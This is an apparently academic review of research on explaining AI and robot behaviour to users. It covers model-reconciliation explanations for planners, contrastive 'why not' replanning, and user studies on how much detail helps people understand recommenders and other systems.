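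Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, let people ask about CoBot's past trips, for example how long it usually takes to escort a visitor to the lab. The program turns each question into a search of the robot's logs, and asks the user about any phrase it doesn't recognise. Towards the end of a test with 133 questions, it interpreted about five in seven correctly without help. Its answers also include the calculation behind the result, which the user didn't ask for but can use to check whether the program misunderstood the question. The questions concern only time and distance, and *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer* (2025) collects users' questions to find out what else robots need to cover.

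Language models have since made it easier to adjust an account on request. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, used one to rewrite a factory robot's wordy comparisons of its past work, and to shorten or clarify them when a user asks. The rewritten versions were shorter and scored better for readability while keeping the meaning. These measurements of the text don't show whether a factory worker learned more from it.

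A longer account is sometimes more useful. In *From Woofs to Words*, Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) tested a robot guide dog with a handful of legally blind people. One version of the robot talked only before setting off. The fullest version compared routes beforehand and described the surroundings on the way. Users rated its speech more useful, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.33, but felt slightly less safe with it. The researchers also count in its favour a higher score on a question about real guide dogs, although the question asked whether people would prefer the real dog.

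In a separate simulation, a language model simulated the blind user. When the robot gave the distance to each destination, the conversation grew from about 85 words to 116. But the simulated user then chose nearer destinations, and the average trip time, including the conversation, fell from 277 seconds to 230.

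## A planner that corrects only what the user has wrong

A robot that chooses its words according to what the listener believes needs a record of those beliefs. Researchers at Arizona State University and IBM added such a record to a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner uses a model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and a list of possible actions with each action's requirements, effects and cost. A plan is optimal if no other plan in the model reaches the goal at a lower total cost.

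Someone who finds a plan odd may have a different model from the planner's. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe a method that the group first presented in 2017. The program stores the planner's model and an estimate of the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in that model too. Each correction must agree with the planner's model, so the program can't use a convenient falsehood to persuade the user.

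The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections after which the user can no longer think of a better plan. It counts as complete even if it covers very little of how the system works.

The same idea would work for Nadia's loan. If she thinks that neither her debts nor her late payment affected her score, she would expect 635 points and a loan. The bank should tell her that her debts lowered her score by 40 points, because her estimate would then fall to 595, below the 600 she needs, and the refusal would make sense. Mentioning only the late payment would lower her estimate to 610, which would not explain the refusal.

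### The robot that tucks its arm

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the method with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to carry a block to another location. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know three facts about the robot:

- A: it can move only with its arm tucked.
- B: it can move only with its torso lowered.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

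Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to this user. The minimally complete explanation is A alone, because a user who knows A can't find a shorter plan.

Suppose the user later reads B in the manual. They still think tucking the arm leaves the torso up, so they think the robot will have to crouch separately before it moves. The plan they accepted now looks like it will fail, even though the robot told them nothing false.

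The minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal for the user whatever else they later learn about the planner's model. Sreedharan and colleagues give B and C as that set for Fetch. The table shows how the plan looks to a user who knows each combination of facts.

| Facts the user knows | Best plan in the user's model | How Fetch's plan looks |
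|---|---|---|
| None | pick up, move, put down | wasteful |
| A | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |
| B | pick up, crouch, move, put down | unworkable |
| C | pick up, move, put down | wasteful |
| A and B | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | unworkable |
| A and C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |
| B and C | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | optimal |
| A, B and C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |

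A and C would do as well as B and C, because in both cases the plan stays optimal when the user learns the missing fact. A and C is the better choice for a system that answers briefly and adds detail on request, because the system can start with A, which already explains the plan, and add C if the user asks for more. B and C can't be split this way, since neither fact explains the plan by itself.

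Sreedharan and colleagues compare the problem to that of doctors, who tell patients less than they tell each other but have to avoid contradicting themselves as treatment goes on.

### What the search costs

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries larger and larger sets of corrections. Each time, it solves the planning problem again to check whether its plan is now optimal in the corrected model. To find a minimally monotonic explanation, it starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. If the two models differ in ten ways, there are 1,024 possible sets of corrections.

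The researchers tested both searches on three standard planning tasks, with four problems each. They created the user's model by deleting random parts of the planner's.

| | Stacking blocks | Planetary rover | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the models | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrections, minimally complete | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Corrections, minimally monotonic | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find, minimally complete | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
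| Seconds to find, minimally monotonic | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

In all eight rover and delivery problems, the two explanations were the same length. Protecting the user from later surprises therefore often takes no extra words, though it may take much more computing. Finding the shorter explanation can also be slow. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

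### Explaining a route to someone with an old map

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In both, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an outdated map. Rubble has blocked some corridors, and collapsed walls have opened others.

In the first study, people played the robot. They saw the true map, the robot's route and the commander's map, and marked the corrections they thought the commander needed. Each person explained twelve routes. The twelve people who could explain as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, whether or not it affected the route. The researchers told another ten people to use as little information as possible, and those ten mostly gave the minimally complete explanation.

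People can evidently find the short answer, but they didn't choose it unprompted. The maps differed in only a few places and nobody had a time limit, so marking every difference took little effort. This result is easier to explain if people are brief to save effort than if they naturally select one or two causes. Many also left written notes, some comparing the robot's route with the alternatives, which suggests that they didn't think map corrections alone were enough.

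In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of twelve maps, they had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could skip a map without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation. The explanation was randomly chosen to contain the minimal corrections, all the differences between the maps, or only the differences that concerned the robot's actions.

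Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. The researchers analysed only those who asked, so the result doesn't show how they would have done without help. The researchers also didn't test monotonic explanations or give anyone new facts afterwards, so nobody could have been misled the way the Fetch user was.

Under the theory, the commander should want an explanation when the robot's route is not the best one on the commander's map. In the study, people didn't request one in about 40 per cent of these cases. Asking took only 5 points off their score, which was worthwhile for someone who would otherwise guess if the explanation raised the chance of a right answer by just over seven percentage points. Sreedharan and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people aren't perfect planners. Someone who hasn't noticed the shorter route on their own map has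 no reason to wonder why the robot didn't take it.

### When the planner doesn't know what the user believes

The researchers in these studies knew exactly what each commander believed, because they had drawn the map. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) describes two ways a planner without such knowledge can go wrong. If it assumes too much about the user's beliefs, its explanation may make no sense to them. If it assumes only what it is sure of, its model of the user is almost empty, so it explains at length things they already know.

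One remedy is to ask the user. If Sreedharan's robot isn't sure about four of the commander's beliefs, she could have any of sixteen models. The robot can look for one explanation that works for all sixteen, but it may include things she already knows. Or it can first ask, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" If she says yes, the robot's route is already the best one in every model she might still have, so it doesn't need to explain anything.

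Asking doesn't necessarily save time. Sreedharan and colleagues compared asking first with giving an explanation designed to fit every model on 30 problems. Asking first never led to more corrections, but when the questions were counted too, the exchange was longer in 19 problems and shorter in only four.

A planner can also learn from what the user asks. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, assume that the user's model is the planner's with some details missing. Their example is a Mars rover that returns to its lander before collecting a rock sample. An operator asks why it didn't go straight to the rock. That plan would fail because sampling requires a battery charge above 75 per cent. Since the operator thinks the direct route would work, their model must lack this requirement.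 The rover can therefore explain only the battery rule and that it recharges at the lander.

An engineer might instead ask why the rover didn't charge from its solar cells on the way. This question shows the engineer already knows about the energy requirements, so the rover has to explain something more technical. With five details that a user might lack, there are up to 32 possible models, and each question rules some of them out. Finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard, but the researchers report that a faster method comes close.

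Their later work deals with users who may have no false beliefs but can't follow the planner's reasoning. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati describe a robot chef that says it can't bake a cake. Its full model includes the movements of its arm and the chance that something will slip. The program removes such details one at a time, as long as the answer to the user's question stays the same. The robot still couldn't bake the cake if its arm moved perfectly and nothing slipped, because it has no whisk and can't mix the batter. It shows the user this simplified model and an imaginary attempt that fails at the mixing step.

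The simplified model works only for that one question. A user who asks why the robot drops eggs would need a model that includes slipping.

Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that the planner should rely on which words the user knows, together with any beliefs it can be confident about. Suppose a user wants to know why a truck can't drive to two places at once. The planner's general rule forbids every pair of simultaneous actions, so stating it in full would mean listing every action in the task, including flights by aeroplanes the user may never have heard of. Their method cuts the rule down to the two truck journeys. A list of familiar words is easier to obtain than a list of beliefs, but it is weaker evidence because, as Vasileiou and Yeoh point out, people can know a word without knowing what it has to do with the task.

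### Six questions for a planner

All of these methods try to fit a single answer to the user. A planner can also let the user ask further questions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes explanation as an exchange that continues until the person receiving the explanation is satisfied.

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that a planner should be able to answer. Researchers have since drawn up similar lists for other kinds of AI system.

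| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later step that this action makes possible |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A plan that includes the user's action, and where it falls short |
| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | Both plans, scored on that measure |
| Why can't you do that? | A missing requirement, or a proof that no plan exists |
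| Why do I need to replan now? | Something the plan relied on that is no longer true |
| Why don't I need to replan now? | Why the unexpected event doesn't affect the plan |

Fox and colleagues warn against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal". A useful answer to the first question may connect actions that are hours apart. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for peak demand in the evening, when the network will be too heavily loaded to make the switch.

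For the second question, they propose running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the user's action and planning again from there. But the planner may immediately undo the user's action and return to its original plan. The fourth question is hard because proving that no plan exists may involve an enormous search, which is difficult to turn into a short argument.

### Turning "why not?" into a new plan

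Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, developed replanning into a five-stage loop. The user asks a question, and the program turns it into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planner's model, finds a new plan and compares it with the old one. The user can then ask another question, which can add to the constraints from earlier questions, as in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), an earlier version of the approach.

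In their example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 units of time. Tom visits shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why he doesn't pick up the pallet there. The program adds "Tom has loaded this pallet" to the goal and plans again. The new plan takes 23.502 units, about 3.5 more.

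The new plan shows that the user's suggestion is slower, but the user has to work out why. In the plan's timetable, Jerry waits next to shelf 6 for about eleven units of time because two robots can't occupy the same place. The program highlights the actions that have changed but doesn't identify the wait as the cause.

To find out which questions the loop should handle, the researchers showed 15 people three animated plans and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were why-questions. Most often, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action at all. In another 35 they asked why it used one action instead of another, and in 17 why it left an action out. The loop can handle 151 of the 168. The researchers had asked people to keep writing until they ran out of questions, so the study shows what people want to know once they are asking, but provides little evidence about whether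 they would have asked on their own.

The loop doesn't need to estimate the user's beliefs, so it is the most direct reply to the objection about guessing them. The user and the planner only have to share names for the objects and actions. But the program still has to interpret the question. If someone asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the program may return a plan in which Tom prepares it for no purpose and then carries on as before. That plan satisfies the constraint but probably doesn't answer what the person wanted to know.

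Lindsay's *Using Generic Subproblems for Understanding and Answering Queries in XAIP* (2020) discusses a similar case from *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018). A user asks why a package goes onto one truck instead of another, and the question has at least four possible meanings. Lindsay suggests that the system check which one the user means by asking, "Are you suggesting allocating truck, t1, to deliver p1 and p2?" Guessing what someone meant by a question is easier than guessing everything they believe, and the user can correct a wrong guess straight away.

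Replanning was usually fast. For each test problem, the median question added less than four seconds, although the planner found no plan within three minutes for 86 of 840 questions. On harder problems, the extra constraint often led to a better plan than the original. Model reconciliation assumes that the planner's plan is already the best one in its own model, but with the loop, a user who asks "why not?" may discover that there was no good reason to prefer the original plan.

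Krarup and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to use the loop until they were satisfied that they understood the warehouse plan. Half saw the old and new plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. People with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average, and the others asked 3.7. Both groups could ask questions, so the comparison is evidence for highlighting but doesn't show whether asking helped. It also relies on people's own reports of their understanding. Some still wanted reasons, and one hoped for an explanation of "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

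### The reasons people give

A planner could supply that logic by finding a detail that accounts for the difference between the two plans. If both plans would take equally long without some rule, that rule explains why one is slower. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether people explain plans this way.

One of their four tasks is to deliver meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. A refrigerated truck can stop at the grocer on its way to the butcher. An unrefrigerated truck has to take a longer route and visit the butcher first, because the meat spoils after 21 minutes. If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the short route, so the spoiling rule explains the delay.

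Twenty people wrote 160 explanations of why a plan was worse or impossible under some restriction. The researchers classed 123 as causal and 37 as merely describing how the plans differed. Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94 per cent) mentioned at least one detail that the researchers could remove from the task in this way. This is not very surprising, because it is hard to explain a slow delivery without mentioning something about the task. A more informative result is that, for 60 per cent of the 265 details people mentioned, removing the detail also removed the whole difference between the plans.

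Of the 151 explanations, 71 gave one reason, 43 gave two, and 37 gave three or more, although the researchers had expected people to give only one. A planner that always stops at one reason would therefore be briefer than these people about half the time.

People also gave reasons that were wrong. Removing 48 of the 265 details made no difference to the gap between the plans. In a satellite task, several people blamed a delay on the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things. A planner can catch such mistakes by removing a detail and planning again before it offers that detail as a reason.

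## How much detail helps: two recommender studies

A planner can check whether a reason is true before offering it, but that check doesn't show how many true reasons a person can use. To find out, researchers have to explain the same system in different amounts of detail and test what people understood. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) did this with a program that recommends music.

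The researchers had some reason to expect short explanations to work best. Rosson and colleagues had found that programmers understood programs in the language Smalltalk up to a hundred times faster with short explanations and a chance to experiment than with traditional teaching. The music service Pandora described its recommendations in a single sentence. But earlier research on how much to explain had mostly compared simple explanations with none.

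### A playlist explained in four ways

Each participant named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening overlapped most with that list, then picked 20 artists those users often played. The 25 most popular songs by each of these 20 made a pool of 500.

To choose from the pool, the program trained 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features of a song such as its tempo or loudness. The training data were songs played by the 15 similar listeners and songs played by people with very different tastes. Every tree then voted on each song in the pool, and the eight songs with the most votes became the playlist. If 93 trees voted for a song, the program's confidence that the participant would like it was 93 per cent.

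The researchers explained all this on paper, in four versions:

| Version | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence shown | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | the real 100 trees, with a few as examples | 15 | yes | yes |
| Middle | one tree | 10 | yes | no |
| Accurate but partial | the real 100 trees, with a few as examples | 5 | no | no |
| Simplified but broad | a rule about one feature | 15 | yes | yes |

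Everyone also received a complete list of the song features the program could use.

The explanations of each song differ in soundness. The 100 trees chose the songs, while the single tree and the one-feature rule came from simpler programs that the researchers trained to imitate those choices. The other columns differ in completeness, which the researchers varied by showing more or fewer similar listeners and answering more or fewer question types from a list by Lim and Dey.

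The sheet with the one-feature rule falsely marked every other feature "Not used for this prediction". The bank's short answer to Nadia named only her debts, and would match the sheet only if it added that nothing else affected her score. None of the four versions was as brief as Pandora's single sentence, so the study compares a moderate amount of detail with a lot.

### What the listeners understood

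Seventeen people aged 19 to 34 took part, none with a background in computer science. Five got the middle version, and four got each of the others. After every song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it. The researchers then counted each person's correct statements about the program, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a mental model score from 0 to 10.

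Scores went as high as 8.4, and people with the full version had three of the top four. Most people with the middle version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the full version to overload people and the middle one to strike the best balance. The simplified but broad version had the second-highest average, while the accurate but partial version produced some of the worst scores.

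With such small groups, luck could account for some of this. If the versions made no difference, one group or another would still take at least three of the top four places about 12 per cent of the time.

The two better versions were the ones with the flow chart. People rarely consulted it, but half of those who did went on to describe the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Only two people mentioned the program's confidence, once each. So the benefit of completeness seems to have depended on what the researchers added. An overview of the process passes Grice's test for an extra detail, because it answers many further questions in advance. It can also be short, since the bank could tell Nadia in one sentence that it adds up points for forty inputs and lends to anyone who reaches 600.

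The middle version may also have done badly because people believed it. Its sheets showed a single tree, but the real program used 100, so anyone who said that the program followed a single path through a tree lost a point. Some people may therefore have lost points for accurately repeating what the sheets showed, though they could still earn credit for saying that a combination of features mattered.

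People with the two complete versions also knew more about the features. On average, they made more correct mentions of song features than the others did (5.5 compared with 4.3) and fewer mentions of features the program didn't use (4.6 compared with 6.3).

The evidence on soundness is harder to interpret. Fewer people understood how the program picked artists when they had the real trees than when they had the one-feature rule. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the complicated tree sheets drew attention away from everything else. People with those sheets looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, and people with the one-feature rule looked at it 1.4 times. But half of the people with the tree sheets had no flow chart. If the average includes them, the other half looked at it about 1.6 times on average, and the trees didn't distract them from it.

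### Questions and wrong guesses

People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information 7.0 times on average, versus 3.3 for everyone else. Kulesza and colleagues treat this as a drawback of sound explanations, but it could be an advantage for a system that can answer follow-up questions, because it means people noticed gaps. The groups that saw the trees included the one with the best scores and one of those with the worst, so having many questions was not in itself a sign of poor understanding.

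In this study, participants' questions went unanswered unless the sheets covered them. One participant, who had read the list of features several times, asked whether the computer had access to a song's lyrics. The researcher refused to answer, and the participant read the list again and concluded, "Oh right, so probably not then."

All 17 people assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Grice's maxim would predict that people take anything missing from the list of features to be irrelevant, but these participants added factors based on their own ideas about what makes people like a song. Similarly, Nadia might suspect that her postcode counted against her even though the bank never mentioned it. If an explanation is complete, it may help to tell people so.

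### Effort and trust

The researchers measured benefit by asking people whether the time would be worth it if the recommendations improved, and whether they would spend as long learning about another recommender. They measured burden with ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The simplified but broad version had the best balance of benefit over burden, more than three times as favourable as that of the middle version or the accurate but partial one. The full version also did well, so people found the two most complete explanations the most worthwhile, even though these were the longest.

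The participants also had unusual reasons to read the explanations. A researcher sat with them and asked about every song, in sessions that lasted up to two hours. Someone playing music at home might never look at a flow chart. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people who had no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any kind of explanation.

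The one serious weakness of the simplified but broad version was that people didn't trust it. It received the three lowest trust ratings, while most people who had the full version gave it high ones. One participant was rightly suspicious that the sheets kept mentioning loudness, and couldn't understand why the program never used energy "or like, anything else".

The trust rating combined two questions, one about whether the explanations were accurate and one about whether they included everything important. People answered both almost identically, with an average difference of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Those with the one-feature rule even rated their explanations as slightly more accurate than complete, though the explanations were actually more complete than accurate. A person who senses something wrong with an explanation may therefore be unable to tell whether it is false or incomplete.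 If Nadia later learns that her late payment counted too, she may decide that the bank lied about her debts.

### Making the system easier to explain

Two years later, several of the same researchers turned these results into design rules. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tell designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people. These rules can conflict. Explaining a model with 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most informative would make the explanation less complete, and explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree would make the explanation less sound.

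Their way out is to build a system that is simple enough to explain in full. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses a method called naive Bayes, which comes down to multiplying ratios:

P(hockey | message) / P(baseball | message) = P(hockey) / P(baseball) × ∏ [P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball)]^count

The first ratio after the equals sign compares the sizes of the two folders. The rest compares how common each word is in hockey messages and in baseball messages, and "count" is the number of times the word appears in the new message. Suppose the folders are the same size, "stanley" is six times as common in hockey messages, and "tiger" is twice as common in baseball messages. A message that contains each word once is then three times as likely to be about hockey as baseball, a probability of 75 per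 cent. If the baseball folder were twice as big, the probability would fall to 60 per cent.

EluciDebug shows both parts. The message's words appear in a cloud, where a word's size shows how strongly it favours one folder and its colour shows which one. A bar chart below compares the folder sizes, and the program's confidence comes last. Users who want more can hover over a word to see why it is that size. They can also use the explanation to change how much a word counts.

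People who used EluciDebug understood the system 52 per cent better than people who used a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The conventional version gave no explanations, so this is good evidence that explanations with user controls help, but it doesn't show that a shorter explanation would have helped less.

### All at once or in steps

The 2013 study varied what people received but not when. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) varied both the depth of an explanation and whether it used progressive disclosure. The explanations described the data an AI system had learned from, including its contents and how it was collected. From such an explanation, Nadia would learn which past borrowers' data the bank had used to build its model.

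Thirty-two people used explanations to assess an AI system, listing its advantages and disadvantages. The explanations were either summarized or detailed, and were shown either all at once or with parts that people could open. Participants rated their own trust, understanding and mental effort.

Detailed explanations took more effort, but people preferred them and reported more trust, fairness and understanding. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, although people felt they had learned more with it. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a workshop paper about the same experiment, adds that even the detailed versions scored only 3.5 out of 7 for mental load. Progressive disclosure may have had little overload to relieve.

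A page about the project on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), identifies the system as a property recommender but gives a different account of the results:

| | Anik and Bunt | *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load | Detail raised it, and steps did not reliably lower it | Detail in steps was about as easy as a summary |
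| Preference | Detailed explanations | Summaries |
| Benefit of steps | People felt they learned more | Better critiques, mainly when the explanation was detailed |

The published version deserves more weight. The conference abstract and the workshop paper agree, and another page on the project website summarises Anik and Bunt's findings in the same way. The claims that detail in steps produced the best critiques, and that steps help more with detailed explanations than with summaries, appear only on the project page.

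The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. According to the project page, each person saw only one of the four versions, which leaves about eight people per version. Groups that small give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction only if it is very large, about twice the typical spread in people's scores. Even if steps made detailed explanations considerably easier, the experiment would probably miss it. However, the published finding that participants consistently preferred detail suggests that people may have compared both depths, in which case the experiment could detect somewhat smaller effects.

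In an earlier study, Anik and Bunt gave 39 people the same information about an automated hiring system's training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected both what people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were.

### Detail during a task and after it

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It adds up the scores of the words it recognises from a list of 600. In the simple version, a gauge shows the overall rating as the user types. The detailed version also highlights each word in a colour that shows how the program scored it.

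The researchers analysed responses from 74 people who used both versions to write about an emotional experience. Beforehand, people expected the detailed version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it and half preferred the simple gauge, and they trusted the two equally. Thirteen people complained that the highlighting was distracting, yet average ratings of mental workload were almost identical for the two versions. One of the 13 would have minded the highlighting less if they could have turned it on and off. The complaint is about being interrupted while writing, so people might have welcomed the same highlighting shortly afterwards.

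Nearly a quarter of the people who preferred the simple gauge wrongly thought that it considered the whole context of their writing. Both versions added up the same word scores, and the detailed version's highlighting made this obvious, along with the program's mistakes. One person rejected the detailed version because it had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant, an error that the gauge also contained but didn't show.

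Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students. Half saw the highlighting as they typed, and the other half saw it only after they finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Pressing the button was part of the procedure, so the study can't show how many people would choose to press it. The researchers used the interviews to look for problems with the explanations, not to compare how well the two groups understood the program.

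Several students wanted to see only the words that mattered most. Others were puzzled that the program counted "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have found that people in low moods use it more. Four of the 12 thought the highlighting contradicted the gauge. They assumed that a text with mostly green words should get a positive rating, but one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones. One student noticed the mismatch and worked out that the program was "weighing certain words".

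On this evidence, Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with a simple explanation and letting people move on to a more accurate one when they are motivated to. The interviews make this idea reasonable but don't test it, and it could backfire if people form a wrong theory from the simple version. In a related paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), they found that transparency helped people who had no theory of how the system worked, but people who already had one could become fixated on the system's flaws and lose confidence in it.

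### Why an easy explanation can leave people wrong

These experiments give little support to the idea that a lot of detail is harmful in itself. The people with the most material about their playlists understood the program best, even though they received all of it at the start except the sheet about each song. But they could choose which sheets to read, and had little to do besides listen and answer questions. The E-meter's highlighting, by contrast, appeared while people were trying to write. The timing of detail may therefore matter more than whether it arrives all at once, but nobody has tested this directly by giving people the same detail either during a task or after it and measuring what they understood.

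A short explanation can also take more effort than a long one. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reading news articles with notices about the use of AI. Readers' eyes rested longer and moved around more with one-line notices than with detailed ones. The interviews suggest that the short notices left people wondering what the AI had done. Ratings of workload didn't differ, and readers said they would ideally like details on demand.

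An explanation can feel easy because it never conflicts with what the reader already believes. The E-meter's gauge fit almost any theory of how the program worked, including the theory that it understood context. The student who discovered that some words count more than others did so only because the highlighting contradicted their first guess, and resolving the contradiction took effort. A designer who removed everything people found confusing would have removed that clue too.

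Effort doesn't guarantee understanding either. Anik and Bunt saw people read some parts of a detailed explanation and skip others, and they warn that detail can make people more confident without teaching them more. Their measure can't rule this out, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information, so their critiques were hard to mark right or wrong. A prediction is easier to mark. If a bank asked Nadia to predict its decision on a changed application, it could run the model to see if she was right.

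## Which questions must be answerable: lists drawn from users

A bank that gives Nadia only one of its reasons must be able to answer her follow-up questions. She might ask how much the late payment counted, whether a smaller loan would have been approved, or where the bank got her credit history. Each question needs different information, which the system must be built to supply. One research team proposed six questions for AI planners to answer. Other researchers have collected questions from users, or from people who design products for them, and sorted them into types.

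### Applications that act without being told

In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey made an early list of such questions for context-aware applications, which use sensors and other background information to act without an instruction. One example is a phone that silences itself when its owner walks into a meeting. The owner never gave the order, so if the phone stays silent all afternoon, he may not know why.

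Lim and Dey wrote scenarios about four such applications and ran two experiments. In the first, they collected people's questions about each scenario. In the second, they offered people particular types of information and measured which types they wanted and whether receiving them was satisfying. The two methods complement each other because people can ask only for what occurs to them, but may accept anything that sounds useful when they choose from a list.

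*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes the types of question that came out of this work. People asked what information the application used, what it produced, how it worked, why it did something, why it didn't do something else, what else it did, and what it would do if things were different. They also asked how certain it was and how they could control it.

People may want an answer and still learn little from it. In a companion experiment that year, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour, with different types of explanation, and tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved understanding and trust. People who read why it had not acted in some other way understood it less well than those who read why it had acted, but still did adequately on the test.

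This result is slightly at odds with Hilton's view that every why-question carries an unspoken "rather than", because a why-not answer addresses that comparison directly. But the researchers decided which type of answer each person read. Someone who had expected the other outcome and asked about it might have got more from the same answer. A reader with no such expectation has to work backwards from what didn't happen to what did.

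### What twenty designers had heard from users

Liao and colleagues at IBM began by surveying techniques for explaining machine learning models and matching each one to the questions it could answer. For example, feature importance for a single prediction answers "why?"

This gave them a question bank with nine categories. They took how, why, why not and what if from Lim and Dey's work. They added "how to be that", which asks for the smallest change that would produce a different prediction, and "how to still be this", which asks how much could change without affecting the prediction. Nadia's $4,000 of debt is an answer to "how to be that". The other three categories cover the model's training data, output and performance.

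The researchers then interviewed 20 people who designed AI products at IBM, including tools for doctors and supply chain managers. Each designer listed questions that users asked about the product, then went through cards with the question bank's categories and said which ones came up. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted a category.

Of the 46 that didn't, 22 had little to do with understanding AI, such as a request to summarise an article. The other 24 led the researchers to add five forms of question:

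- how the system would change over time
- how the user could change it
- why it used a particular feature or piece of data
- what a term meant
- what results other people had got

An explanation could fit a question category and still not be useful. One designer tried LIME, a feature importance method, on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME could show that a pair of trousers was unlikely to sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Other designers found that highlighting the words behind a prediction didn't explain why the system had made an obvious mistake. In both cases, the explanation answered a "why" question when the designers needed an answer to a "why not" question, and the model often lacks information about which alternative the user has in mind.

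When designers ranked the cards by priority, why and why-not questions were often at the top. These questions came up for every product, usually after something unexpected happened. Questions about the data and the output mattered more when people were starting to use a system. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. Several designers thought confidence scores were useless because users couldn't tell from a percentage whether to rely on the result.

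What-if and how-to-be-that questions also ranked low, and the designers could recall users asking only three of them. This is weak evidence that people don't want such answers, because few commercial products offered them at the time, and Liao and colleagues note that people may start to ask for a type of explanation once they know it exists. Nadia might never think to ask for the smallest change that would get her the loan, although few answers would be more useful to her.

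In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a guide for choosing techniques. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 11 software functions from it.

### What people would ask a household robot

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer*, Lennart Wachowiak and colleagues at King's College London recruited 100 potential users online. The participants watched short videos of robots doing housework, such as making a bed or folding a T-shirt, and read reports that a robot might give its owner at the end of the day. They then wrote questions the robot should be able to answer about its behaviour and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

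The researchers kept 1,893 questions and dropped 144, most of which were commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories without starting from an existing list. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79 per cent of them. Some disagreements arose because a question was ambiguous. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks.

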